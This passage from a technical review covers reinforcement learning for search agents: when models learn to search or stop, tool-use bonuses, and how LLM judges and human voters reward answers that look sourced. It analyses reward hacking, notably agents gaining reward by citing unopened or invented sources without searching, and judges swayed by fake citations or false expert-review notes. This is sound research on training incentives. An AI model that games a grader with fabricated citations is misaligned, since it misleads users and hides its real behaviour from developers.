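| MetaRAG without the consistency reward | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| MetaRAG, checking only for over-search | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| MetaRAG, checking only for under-search | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| MetaRAG, also rewarding consistency in wrong answers | 39.6% | 1.12 |

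The consistency reward cut searches by 25% with almost no loss of accuracy, which is the clearest evidence for it. The comparison with Search-R1 is less informative, because Lin and colleagues measured 38.1% accuracy and 1.64 searches for Search-R1 on the same Qwen model. MetaRAG is more accurate than that but searches about as often.

GiGPO is the fairest comparison because Qi and colleagues ran it themselves. MetaRAG scored 1.9 points higher than GiGPO but made 21% more searches. With 7 billion parameters, MetaRAG scored 45.4% to GiGPO's 43.9% and made 39% more searches. A developer who mainly wants fewer searches might prefer the version of MetaRAG that checks only for over-search. It searched as often as GiGPO and scored 1.5 points higher, only 0.4 points below the full method.

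The last row shows why a wrong answer must get no reward. When the model was rewarded for consistency even if its answer was wrong, searches and accuracy both fell. A model can be perfectly consistent by treating its guesses as knowledge and answering without searching.

### Collapse into never searching

Training can lead a model to stop searching even without a penalty for searching. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate, with the option of looking up idioms, names and background facts. The reward depended mainly on translation quality. Trained this way from the start, the model ended up retrieving on 0–0.1% of inputs.

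An outcome reward favours whichever currently scores higher, searching or answering from memory. This explains why the model stopped searching here, while Search-R1 learned to search on everything. Small models do badly on trivia from memory, so even clumsy searches help. But they can usually produce a decent translation unaided, and Li and colleagues found that the model's early queries were poor and often badly formatted. Searching therefore scored worse at first, and the model stopped doing it before its queries could improve.

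Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in *ToolVision* with a model that answers questions about images and can crop them, read text in them or count objects. Under an outcome reward, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

Li and colleagues prevented the collapse with a training schedule.

1. They made the model retrieve, scored the resulting translations and kept the best 40%.
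2. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, which taught it to write usable queries but also to retrieve every time.
3. They began reinforcement learning with a temporary penalty on retrieval, so that the model would try translating directly again. They then removed the penalty and continued until the model settled.

A model has to be able to both search and answer from memory before rewards can be used to train it to choose well between them. SAAS starts its penalties late in training for the same reason.

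The next table compares the resulting model with one that had collapsed into never retrieving and one that a retrieval bonus had taught to retrieve every time. The scores measure translation errors, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0 is perfect.

| Translation task | Never | Always | Learned choice | Retrieved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, English to Chinese | −2.25 | −2.24 | −1.85 | 77.0% |
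| Texts needing background knowledge, English to Chinese | −5.10 | −4.98 | −4.58 | 52.2% |
| Texts needing background knowledge, English to German | −7.14 | −6.86 | −5.98 | 43.0% |
| Subtitles, English to Russian | −7.09 | −7.02 | −6.64 | 88.6% |

Always retrieving was barely better than never retrieving, while the model that learned when to retrieve beat both on every task. Some of that gain comes from the training itself, not just from choosing well, because only that model went through the full training schedule. A cleaner test would force the finished model to always retrieve or never retrieve.

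### Measuring with and without the tool

A bonus for using tools, the obvious remedy for collapse, can teach a model to use them when they don't help. Mao and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.2 for every correct answer that used a tool without errors. The model made more pointless calls, such as displaying an unchanged image, and did worse on all nine benchmarks than one that received the bonus only where tools seemed to help.

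To find those questions, they tested an 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The model first answered each question 16 times with tools disabled. If it was right eight times or fewer, it tried the question eight more times with tools available but optional.

| Result | Bonus for a correct answer that used a tool | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| With tools available, at least two correct answers used one and at most one didn't | 0.5 | 8,460 |
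| With tools available, exactly one correct answer used one | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| Correct 9–15 times out of 16 with tools disabled | 0 | 9,980 |

The researchers dropped questions that the model always got right without tools, and hard questions where tools showed no clear benefit. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the model scored 77.0% with the uniform bonus and 85.9% with the targeted one.

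Testing both conditions comes closer to the definition of a necessary search than a solve rate does, since it can separate questions the model can answer only with a tool from questions it can't answer either way. But the rule for the 0.5 bonus never compares accuracy with tools to accuracy without them. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time either way and calls a tool every time it can. The tool doesn't improve accuracy, yet the question has about a 73% chance of earning the full bonus. Mao and colleagues argue that a model with no incentive to use tools will answer directly when it can, but the evidence on over-search suggests otherwise, at least for search tools. Subtracting the success rate without tools from the success rate with them would fix the bonus rule without more sampling.

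The same approach would suit factual search. Developers could run each training question with search blocked and with search available, then reward searching in proportion to the difference in results. SAAS does something similar, but reduces the comparison to three categories.

### Larger models and harder questions

The evidence for AdaSearch, SAAS and MetaRAG comes from similar experiments. All three were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and were tested mainly on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues found similar results with a different retrieval algorithm, but it searched the same copy of Wikipedia.

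Slightly larger models give similar results. AdaSearch on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the plain call penalty by 2.1 points of exact match and 4.2 points of F1. Qi and colleagues trained MetaRAG on Qwen3-14B, where it scored 46.5% with 1.36 searches per question, while GiGPO scored 45.6% with 1.05.

Qi and colleagues also tested their trivia-trained 7-billion-parameter models on BrowseComp-Plus, whose harder questions require long searches for obscure facts. MetaRAG scored 3.5% with 3.14 searches per question, ahead of GiGPO's 2.7%. An untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.6% with 0.92 searches. Scores this low are mostly evidence that the models can't do the task, so we can't learn much from them about when a capable model would search.

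The best evidence on a frontier model comes from translation. Li and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged and trained a small Qwen model to decide when to retrieve information for Claude and what to look up, rewarding the small model according to the quality of Claude's translation. They compared this with Claude translating alone and with Claude prompted to make its own retrieval decisions. The percentages are retrieval rates.

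| Translation task | Claude alone | Claude decides | Trained Qwen decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, Chinese to English | −0.92 | −0.99 (3.4%) | −0.94 (1.9%) |
| Idioms, English to Chinese | −0.99 | −1.12 (11.8%) | −0.97 (10.2%) |
| Background knowledge, English to Chinese | −1.85 | −1.71 (11.1%) | −1.62 (50.3%) |
| Background knowledge, English to German | −1.25 | −1.27 (16.1%) | −1.04 (25.1%) |

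For English-to-Chinese idioms, the trained policy retrieved on 77.0% of inputs when Qwen was translating and 10.2% when Claude was. For Chinese-to-English idioms, the rates were 30.6% and 1.9%. The training method was the same, so the policy seems to have adapted to each translator's existing knowledge. The Claude results also show that a developer can train the decision to search without access to the larger model's weights. Qwen also wrote the queries, so better queries may account for some of the improvement in quality.

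The translation study is also the only one of these to test a learned decision to retrieve on a live search engine, which it used for the Russian subtitles. It is the only one to reward long text, and half of its quality score came from an LLM judge. Translations don't cite sources, so the judge couldn't favour citations. The experiments on factual questions rewarded short answers that matched a reference, and none tested whether the learned decisions persist when a judge grades a full written response.

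## How judges and reward models score answers that look sourced

Unlike exact match, an LLM judge reads the whole response, so links or extra detail can affect its verdict. The verdict may also depend on whether the judge's input shows that the assistant searched the web.

### Four reasons to prefer a searched answer

Suppose a user asks when Claude Shannon was born, and the closed-book answer is one sentence giving the date. An answer written after a search can differ from it in four ways.

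| What the search adds | Example | When it deserves extra credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The closed-book answer had the wrong year, and the search corrected it | Always |
| Visible citations | The same sentence with a link to a page about Shannon | If the page supports the date and the user wants a source |
| Length or detail | A second sentence about where he was born | If the user can use the detail |
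| Knowledge of the search | A note telling the judge that the assistant searched the web | Never, if the answers are otherwise the same |

A simple model of the judge's score is

$$\text{score} = \beta_q q + \beta_c c + \beta_l l + \beta_s s$$

where q is how well the answer meets the user's request, c is the number of citations, l is the length, and s is 1 if the judge knows that a search took place and 0 otherwise. Any real value that a citation or detail has for the user is already part of q. The other three terms are credit beyond the answer's merit, so an unbiased judge would have β_c, β_l and β_s equal to zero.

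Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They call it bias when a feature irrelevant to the task systematically changes the verdict while quality stays fixed, and error when the judge misjudges the quality. For example, a judge that accepts the wrong birth year because it doesn't know the right one has made an error, while a judge that switches to the wrong year after someone adds a citation for it is biased.

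Holding quality fixed is hard because searching often improves the answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), access to search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27–42 percentage points, so a judge that preferred the searched answers would usually have been right.

Citations can also be evidence of accuracy, but only if the judge checks them. In answers to the open questions in the same study, 6 of 694 citations failed to support the attached claim when the answer was up to date, compared with 27 of 33 when it was out of date. A judge could use this difference to spot outdated answers if it opened the cited pages instead of only counting links.

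### What voters reward in Search Arena

The largest set of evidence is the human votes in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which ran a public website where users typed a request, saw responses from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks in the spring of 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Developers can train reward models on votes like these.

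They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores, and added terms for features of the responses:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's overall strength, x_k is the scaled difference between the two responses on feature k, and σ converts the total to a probability. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. If x_k is measured in standard deviations, as is usual in this kind of analysis, then between two equally strong models, a response with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the votes, and a response one standard deviation longer would win about 58%. The length coefficient was 0.156 for factual lookups, so voters cared less about length when they wanted a specific fact.

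These preferences could be reasonable if responses with more citations were better supported. To test this, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each response into claims, read the cited pages, and decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have given almost as much credit for citing an irrelevant page as for citing one that supported the claim.

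This is the best evidence that people reward the appearance of sourcing, but it has weaknesses. A language model labeled the citations, and if it confused supporting citations with irrelevant ones, that would have made the two coefficients more similar. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, so readers may have found them useful. The evidence is also only correlational. The analysis adjusts for each model's overall strength, but a model may have found more to cite in its better responses.

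Models that cited more sources weren't always more popular. Reasoning models generally did better in the votes but cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. Citing Wikipedia had a small negative coefficient (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its articles were often too broad, or too slow to update for questions about current events.

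A scorer can learn the same preference for more citations without any human votes. In Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preference model given only surface features of citations gave higher scores to answers with more citations.

### One model with and without search

Miroyan and colleagues also ran a test that removes two of the four possible reasons for preferring a searched answer. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena with and without web search, and turned off inline citations in the search version. Users of that arena usually assume that models answer without outside information. Voters therefore saw no citations and had little reason to think a model had searched, so the remaining possible reasons are accuracy and length or detail.

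| Result in general chat | Votes |
|---|---|
| Preferred the version with search | 143 |
| Preferred the version without search | 156 |
| Tie | 245 |

Voters had no significant overall preference between the versions with and without search. On factual lookups, they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012), which Miroyan and colleagues attribute to its more precise figures, dates and names. Voters also seemed to prefer the version without search for tasks such as editing text, where it often used more lists and headings.

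The evidence on factual lookups is weaker than the p-value suggests. The published p-value for the overall result, 0.244, matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. If the same is true for factual lookups, the usual two-sided value is about 0.024. The analysis covered eight types of request, so even with no real preferences, there would be an 18% chance of at least one result that strong. But search should help most with factual lookups, so it would be strange to dismiss the result as luck.

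A second test, in the search arena, compared Gemini without search to other models with search. The models with search won 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and their advantage on factual lookups was much clearer (p = 0.00006). But this comparison can't separate the four reasons, because the models were different, citations were visible, and users knew they were on a site for testing search.

These results suggest that people prefer searched answers to factual questions for reasons other than links. Nobody graded the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear whether people were responding to correct facts or to details that merely sound precise.

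### When every answer has citations

Scientists seem to judge citations differently from the public. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers chose between two answers to scientific questions. They then had four open language models judge the same pairs. The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a given feature grew by one standard deviation.

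| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The researchers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. All four models favoured diversity more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to compare responses, also heavily penalised the total number of citations.

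This seems to contradict the Search Arena result, perhaps largely because the two studies measure citations differently. Hou and colleagues define diversity as entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.

| Answer | Total citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites one paper four times | 4 | 0 |
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2 |
| Cites the same four papers twice each | 8 | 2 |
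| Cites eight papers once each | 8 | 3 |

The coefficient for the total holds diversity fixed, so it compares the second row with the third. The researchers' dislike of a higher total is therefore mostly a dislike of repeated citations. Moving from the second row to the fourth raises both measures, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Search Arena didn't separate the two measures, so its coefficient may include a preference for a wider range of sources. The readers also differed, and an expert checking a literature summary is more likely than a casual user to be annoyed by a string of references.

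A second dataset, ResearchQA, had only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. Human experts again preferred diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer in total (−6.5). They also penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1). None of the four language models significantly penalised either a high total or a mismatch. Skywork's strong penalty for citations therefore didn't recur, although 169 pairs are too few to rule out a smaller effect. Humans favoured diversity more here than Llama (+7.8) or Gemma (+8.8) did, so language models don't always favour it more than people do.

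Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong past years, impossible future years and scrambled titles all made the judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges mostly missed the swapped addresses because they couldn't open the pages. But every judge penalized a random wrong year in the past more than an impossible year in the future, so they weren't only checking whether the references were plausible.

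The instructions told the models to consider "appropriate use of citations", so some credit for good references was part of the task rather than a sign of bias.

Every answer in both datasets had citations, so we can't use the results to predict how a judge would compare a sourced answer with an unsourced one. For example, Skywork's SciArena coefficients are a poor guide to the effect of adding a single link to the answer about Shannon, because a first citation has a different effect from a ninth. The link raises total citations from 0 to 1 and leaves diversity at 0, so the coefficients would imply that it makes the answer less likely to win.

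### Fake references

Experiments that add a citation to a finished answer come closer to isolating its effect. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, introduced a set of such tests called CALM. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and had a language model invent a book reference, web address or quotation to support the worse one. They measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Because a verdict sometimes changes even when the answers don't, they also repeated the original comparison unchanged.

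| Judge | Same verdict on repeating | Same verdict with a fake citation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The last column estimates how many verdicts changed because of the citation. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when the citation was added, but it changed nearly as many when the input stayed the same. Web addresses had the least effect of the three formats, which is somewhat reassuring because they most resemble the links that a search tool provides.

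Ye, Wang and colleagues describe the effect as trust in authority, and in their case studies the judge openly favoured answers with fake citations. But the figures in the table include changed verdicts in either direction. A judge that wrongly chose the worse answer, then rejected it because of a suspicious reference, would look just as biased as one that was persuaded by the reference.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested fake citations on both the worse and the better answer. It used eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing an explanation. These models avoided whichever answer had the fake citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

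They also tested five ordinary LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding fake citations to the better answer turned these judges' verdicts against it too, so current judges may not be as easily impressed by references as some judges in 2024 seem to have been.

Penalising a fake citation may also be good judgement, although rewarding one is clearly a mistake. One of the examples cites a page in an invented mathematics book to show that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. A made-up source can mislead a reader, so adding one makes an otherwise good answer worse. In the earlier formula, it lowers q as well as raising c. Lukassen and colleagues also say that penalising fake citations may not be a mistake, and they call for a test with real ones.

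Some tests also change too many things at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated citations, the names of institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers. If a judge then prefers the wrong answer, any of the three could be responsible.

A judge that only checks sources can be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models' judgments of whether cited sources were relevant with reference labels. According to the labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant, but the models rated only 42.9–72.0% as relevant. A reward based on such a check would score many good citations too low, and training could teach a model to cite too little.

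### Length and detail

Answer length is hard to separate from searching, because search results give a model more to write about. In Hou and colleagues' tests, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers on both datasets, by 5.9 to 11.2 points on ResearchQA. Telling them not to left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged. Skywork had no clear preference for length.

Newer judges may penalize extra text that adds nothing. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer without adding information, all five LLM judges from 2026 became significantly less reliable at choosing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, rewarded padding. A judge that penalizes padding can still give too much credit for extra facts, which a search usually adds. Zhou and colleagues list a preference for specific numbers and technical terms as a bias separate from length. The Search Arena voters who preferred searched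 answers when the citations were hidden could have been showing that bias or rewarding better information.

Researchers have tested reward models less than prompted judges on these points. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models that output a score and eleven that write out a judgement, and found significant biases in both groups across 12 types of bias. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, but they did test typed decision models, which work in a similar way. In four of their tests, including the one with fake citations on the worse answer, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts would affect a reward based on the probability, even though a count of changed verdicts would miss them.

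### Labels that describe where an answer came from

The fourth possible reason is that the judge's input shows that a search took place. The closest experiments attach labels to answers without changing the text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge pairs of human-written answers to everyday factual questions. For example, they labelled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels and repeated the comparison.

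GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date than when it had the older one. The shift was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37 for Llama 3. Labels for the type of author had smaller effects on these questions. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written by 6 points, and answers from an "expert" over those from an unknown source by 18.

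The date label matters most for search, since a searched answer is more likely to look current. A judge that can't check a fact could reasonably treat a recent date as weak evidence that the answer is right, but shifts of 30 points or more seem too large here, because the labels were arbitrary and the judge could read both answers in full.

The judges' explanations rarely showed that the labels had influenced their verdicts. On factual questions, four of the six judges gave explanations that never mentioned the dates. Gemma's and Qwen's explanations mentioned them about half the time, but the dates influenced their verdicts just as much. A developer therefore can't rule out a preference for searched answers just because a judge's explanations don't mention searching.

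Judges that can investigate can still be misled by a false claim of expert review. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether another agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that the judge had previously got right. With two Claude judges, 67–75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the correct conclusion.

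A note that named a source but made no claim about the work had about the same effect as meaningless text of equal length. Telling a judge "the assistant searched the web" might therefore have little effect unless the judge takes it as a claim that the answer is correct. This is only a guess, because none of the labels in either study mentioned a search.

### Judges that trust their own memory

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sourced answer because it conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judges to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a different answer. A judge following the instructions should accept an answer that matches the new reference, even if it would otherwise mark that answer wrong.

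The researchers replaced each reference answer with either a random answer of the same type, such as any person's name, or a plausible wrong answer. The table shows the change in grading accuracy in percentage points. SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change. Half of the answers should pass, so a judge would score 50% by guessing.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
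|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −48.7 | −22.0 | −32.8 | −8.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | −49.3 | −19.1 | −28.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | −13.8 | −3.5 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when researchers replaced the reference answers with random ones. Its most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the replacements agreed with the model's beliefs, the drop almost disappeared. This is good evidence that GPT-4o erred because the references conflicted with its memory, rather than because it had trouble following the instructions.

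A judge like this could discourage the searches that matter most. Suppose its memory still has Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain. A model that searches and answers "Luis Enrique" might lose to one that answers "Thomas Tuchel" from memory. Judges often grade open-ended responses without a reference answer, so they have even less to correct outdated information.

The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the worst results. A search that finds a new fact usually produces a plausible answer, not a random name, and plausible replacements did much less damage. The judges also accepted replacements more often when the question was about a fast-changing fact. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. With weaker judges, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. It reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible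 references, but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones.

Judges don't always favour their memory over the material they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could spot out-of-date documents when they had both the texts and a separate record. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults they could have found in the texts. Warning Gemini and GPT-5.5 that the record might be incomplete restored most or all of the missed detections but also brought back false alarms. The judges seemed to switch from trusting one source to trusting the other, instead of weighing the two case by case.

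### The missing comparison

The direct way to measure sourced-answer bias is to show an LLM judge two equally correct answers to the same question, one from memory and one from a search. None of these studies did that, and a search of the preprint server arXiv found no other study that did. The closest is Miroyan and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with and without search, but its judges were people, and nobody checked that the answers were equally correct.

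The test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly both with and without search, then add one feature at a time to the closed-book answer. One version would include a real citation that supports the answer, another would include extra detail from the search, and a third would include only a note that the assistant had searched. A judge would compare each version with the original in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. If the citation made the judge choose an answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, about the size of the effect in Search Arena, the researchers would need roughly 780 untied verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

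They would also need to include some requests that ask for a source, to check whether the judge gives more credit for a citation when the user needs one.

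## Whether search penalties cancel a judge's preference for sourced answers

A developer could train a search agent with a judge that favours sourced answers and also charge the agent for each search call. The judge's preference would push the model towards searching, and the penalty would push it away. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score in a way that makes the two easy to compare:

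$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Subtracting a penalty λ for each of n search calls gives

$$R = r_{\text{true}} + B - \lambda n + \epsilon$$

In the calculations below, r_true is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and B is a fixed bonus b for any answer that looks sourced. The results follow from this formula, not from experiments.

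### The bonus against the penalty

Suppose four of the eight correct rollouts in a group answered from memory, and the other four searched once and cited a page. The search penalty λ is 0.05, and there is no noise. If the judge's bonus b for a sourced answer is 0.08, the answers from memory get a reward of 1 and the searched answers get 1.03. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, so training favours searching. If b is 0.02, the searched answers get only 0.97, the signs reverse, and training favours answering from memory. The size of the gap makes no difference, so a bonus of 0.051 would favour searching as strongly as a bonus of 0.5.

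A call penalty usually applies only to correct answers, so it doesn't offset the extra credit a judge may give a wrong answer for looking researched. If all eight answers are wrong, the searched ones earn the bonus b and the others earn 0, so any bonus above zero favours searching.

The next table shows the average advantage of the searching rollouts minus that of the closed-book ones. In the mixed group, half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones came after a search.

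| Group of eight | Bonus of 0.08 | Bonus of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| Half correct | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| All wrong | +2.00 | +2.00 |

Encouraging a model to search on questions it gets wrong can be useful, and IKEA deliberately adds an incentive to do so. The judge's bonus is a poor substitute because it goes to any wrong answer that looks sourced, regardless of how good the search was.

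In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a small bonus can greatly change a model's behavior when most of its answers are wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining to answer. The model declined 1.7% of questions when declining earned nothing and 99.9% when it earned 0.05. A version that had first learned from successful searches declined only 23.9%, even with a reward of 0.20. A small bonus is therefore most dangerous early in training, before the model can earn the main reward.

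If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap of 2 in the all-correct group shrinks to about 0.3. The larger of the bonus and the penalty still determines what the model learns on average, but the model learns it more slowly.

The comparison also changes with the number of searches, because the judge adds its bonus only once for an answer that looks sourced, while the penalty applies to every search. With b = 0.08 and λ = 0.05, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 with no search, 1.03 with one and 0.98 with two. Training then favours one search, even for Claude Shannon's birth date. If the agent used to make three or four searches per question, its average would fall sharply, and the developer might think the penalty had worked even though the agent would still be looking up facts it knows.

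HDPO calculates separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency, which could make the judge's bias harder to cancel. If the judge's score replaces the accuracy reward, then in a group where every answer is correct, even a bonus of 0.001 gives searching a lead of 2. The efficiency advantage has a weight of 0.15 and reduces that lead by only 0.30. Noise in the judge's scores would also weaken this effect. With the same random error of 0.1, a bonus of 0.02 gives searching a lead of only about 0.2, which is too small to overcome the penalty.

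AdaSearch's design avoids the need to offset a judge's preference for sourced answers with a search penalty. Its first stage compares searched answers only with other searched answers, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. Its second stage rewards the model for correctly predicting whether it can answer from memory, and no judge scores the full response. The bias could return if a judge, instead of exact match, decided which answers from memory were correct.

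### Citing without searching

So far, every searched answer has looked sourced and no closed-book answer has. But a real model can search and leave out the link, or write a citation from memory. The penalty depends on search calls and the bonus depends on whether the answer looks sourced, so citing without searching earns the highest reward.

The table assumes a group of eight correct answers, two of each kind, with a bonus of 0.08.

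| Correct answer | Reward, λ = 0.05 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 0.10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, no citation | 1.00 | −0.32 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
| From memory, with a citation | 1.08 | +1.38 | 1.08 | +1.41 |
| One search, no citation | 0.95 | −1.38 | 0.90 | −1.41 |
| One search, with a citation | 1.03 | +0.32 | 0.98 | −0.16 |

Doubling the penalty makes searching for a source score lower than giving a plain answer, but citing a source without searching still scores highest. A developer who measured only search calls would see over-search disappear, while users received more links that the model had never opened. Some of those links might be right, since a model can reproduce the address of a well-known page, but the judge in this example gives the same score to an invented one.

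After post-training (the stages that follow general text prediction), models already invent citations readily. In a study published in November 2026, Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve open models from three families, at four stages of development from the base model to reinforcement learning. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source at all. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before testing any model.

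Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. The clearest result came from changing only the prompt to ask for citations, which made post-trained models fabricate much more and the three base models fabricate less, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points, but one of the additions was a base model that also fabricated more when asked for citations. The rise in post-trained models is therefore more dependable than the fall in base models. Asking for citations raised fabrication more than asking for an equally long answer did (by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the registered one), so longer answers don't fully explain the rise.

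These rates may be somewhat too high because a language model checked the citations by searching the web and sometimes failed to confirm works that exist.

Naboulsi's main prediction was that, if rewards drive fabrication, post-training would increase it most where inventing a source is most tempting. The study did not find this effect. With twelve models, it had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected effect, which left some room for doubt. With fifteen, the chance was 83% and the estimate was slightly negative.

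Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking and answers "possibly, but not proven". A scorer that used only surface features of citations preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, so a poorly designed reward could encourage fabrication. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which may lead them to invent more citations when asked for them, even without a reward for looking sourced. The study didn't vary the reward during training, which would be needed to settle the cause.

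For a developer who adds a penalty for search calls, why a model writes citations without searching matters less than whether it does. If the model already does this before training, the judge's bonus for sourced answers only has to make it more common.

### Rewards that pay for tool use

Some developers deliberately reward tool use. Their results partly test the calculations, because a reward for calling a tool works like a judge's bonus that the model can't earn without calling the tool.

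Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models to answer questions about images using a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. Most of their experiments used a plain outcome reward. To check whether their findings depended on this reward, they also tried adding 0.1 when a model used the tool and answered correctly.

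The bonus made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, use it more both on questions it couldn't answer unaided and on questions it could. The model corrected more mistakes but also spoiled more answers that would have been right. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had already learned to use the tool, and the bonus barely changed its behaviour. A bonus of this size can therefore cause overuse, but it doesn't always.

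Encouraging more tool calls made sense because, after training with the plain outcome reward, Qwen2.5-VL still failed many questions without trying the tool. Two of the researchers inspected 100 such failures and judged that the model should have used the tool in 82 of them. But the bonus for tool calls was too crude, because it was the same whether or not the tool had helped.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, pay for search effort because a search engine may miss the right page until the agent has tried several names or phrasings. An outcome reward gives a successful agent little reason to keep exploring. Leaving aside their penalties for bad formatting and repetition, the reward is

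$$R = 0.9\,y\,\big(1 + \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15)\big)$$

where N is the number of tool calls and y is a judge's rating of correctness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after ten calls and 0.99 after 20. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing however much the agent searched. The cap is also low enough that extra calls can never lift an answer above one with a better correctness rating.

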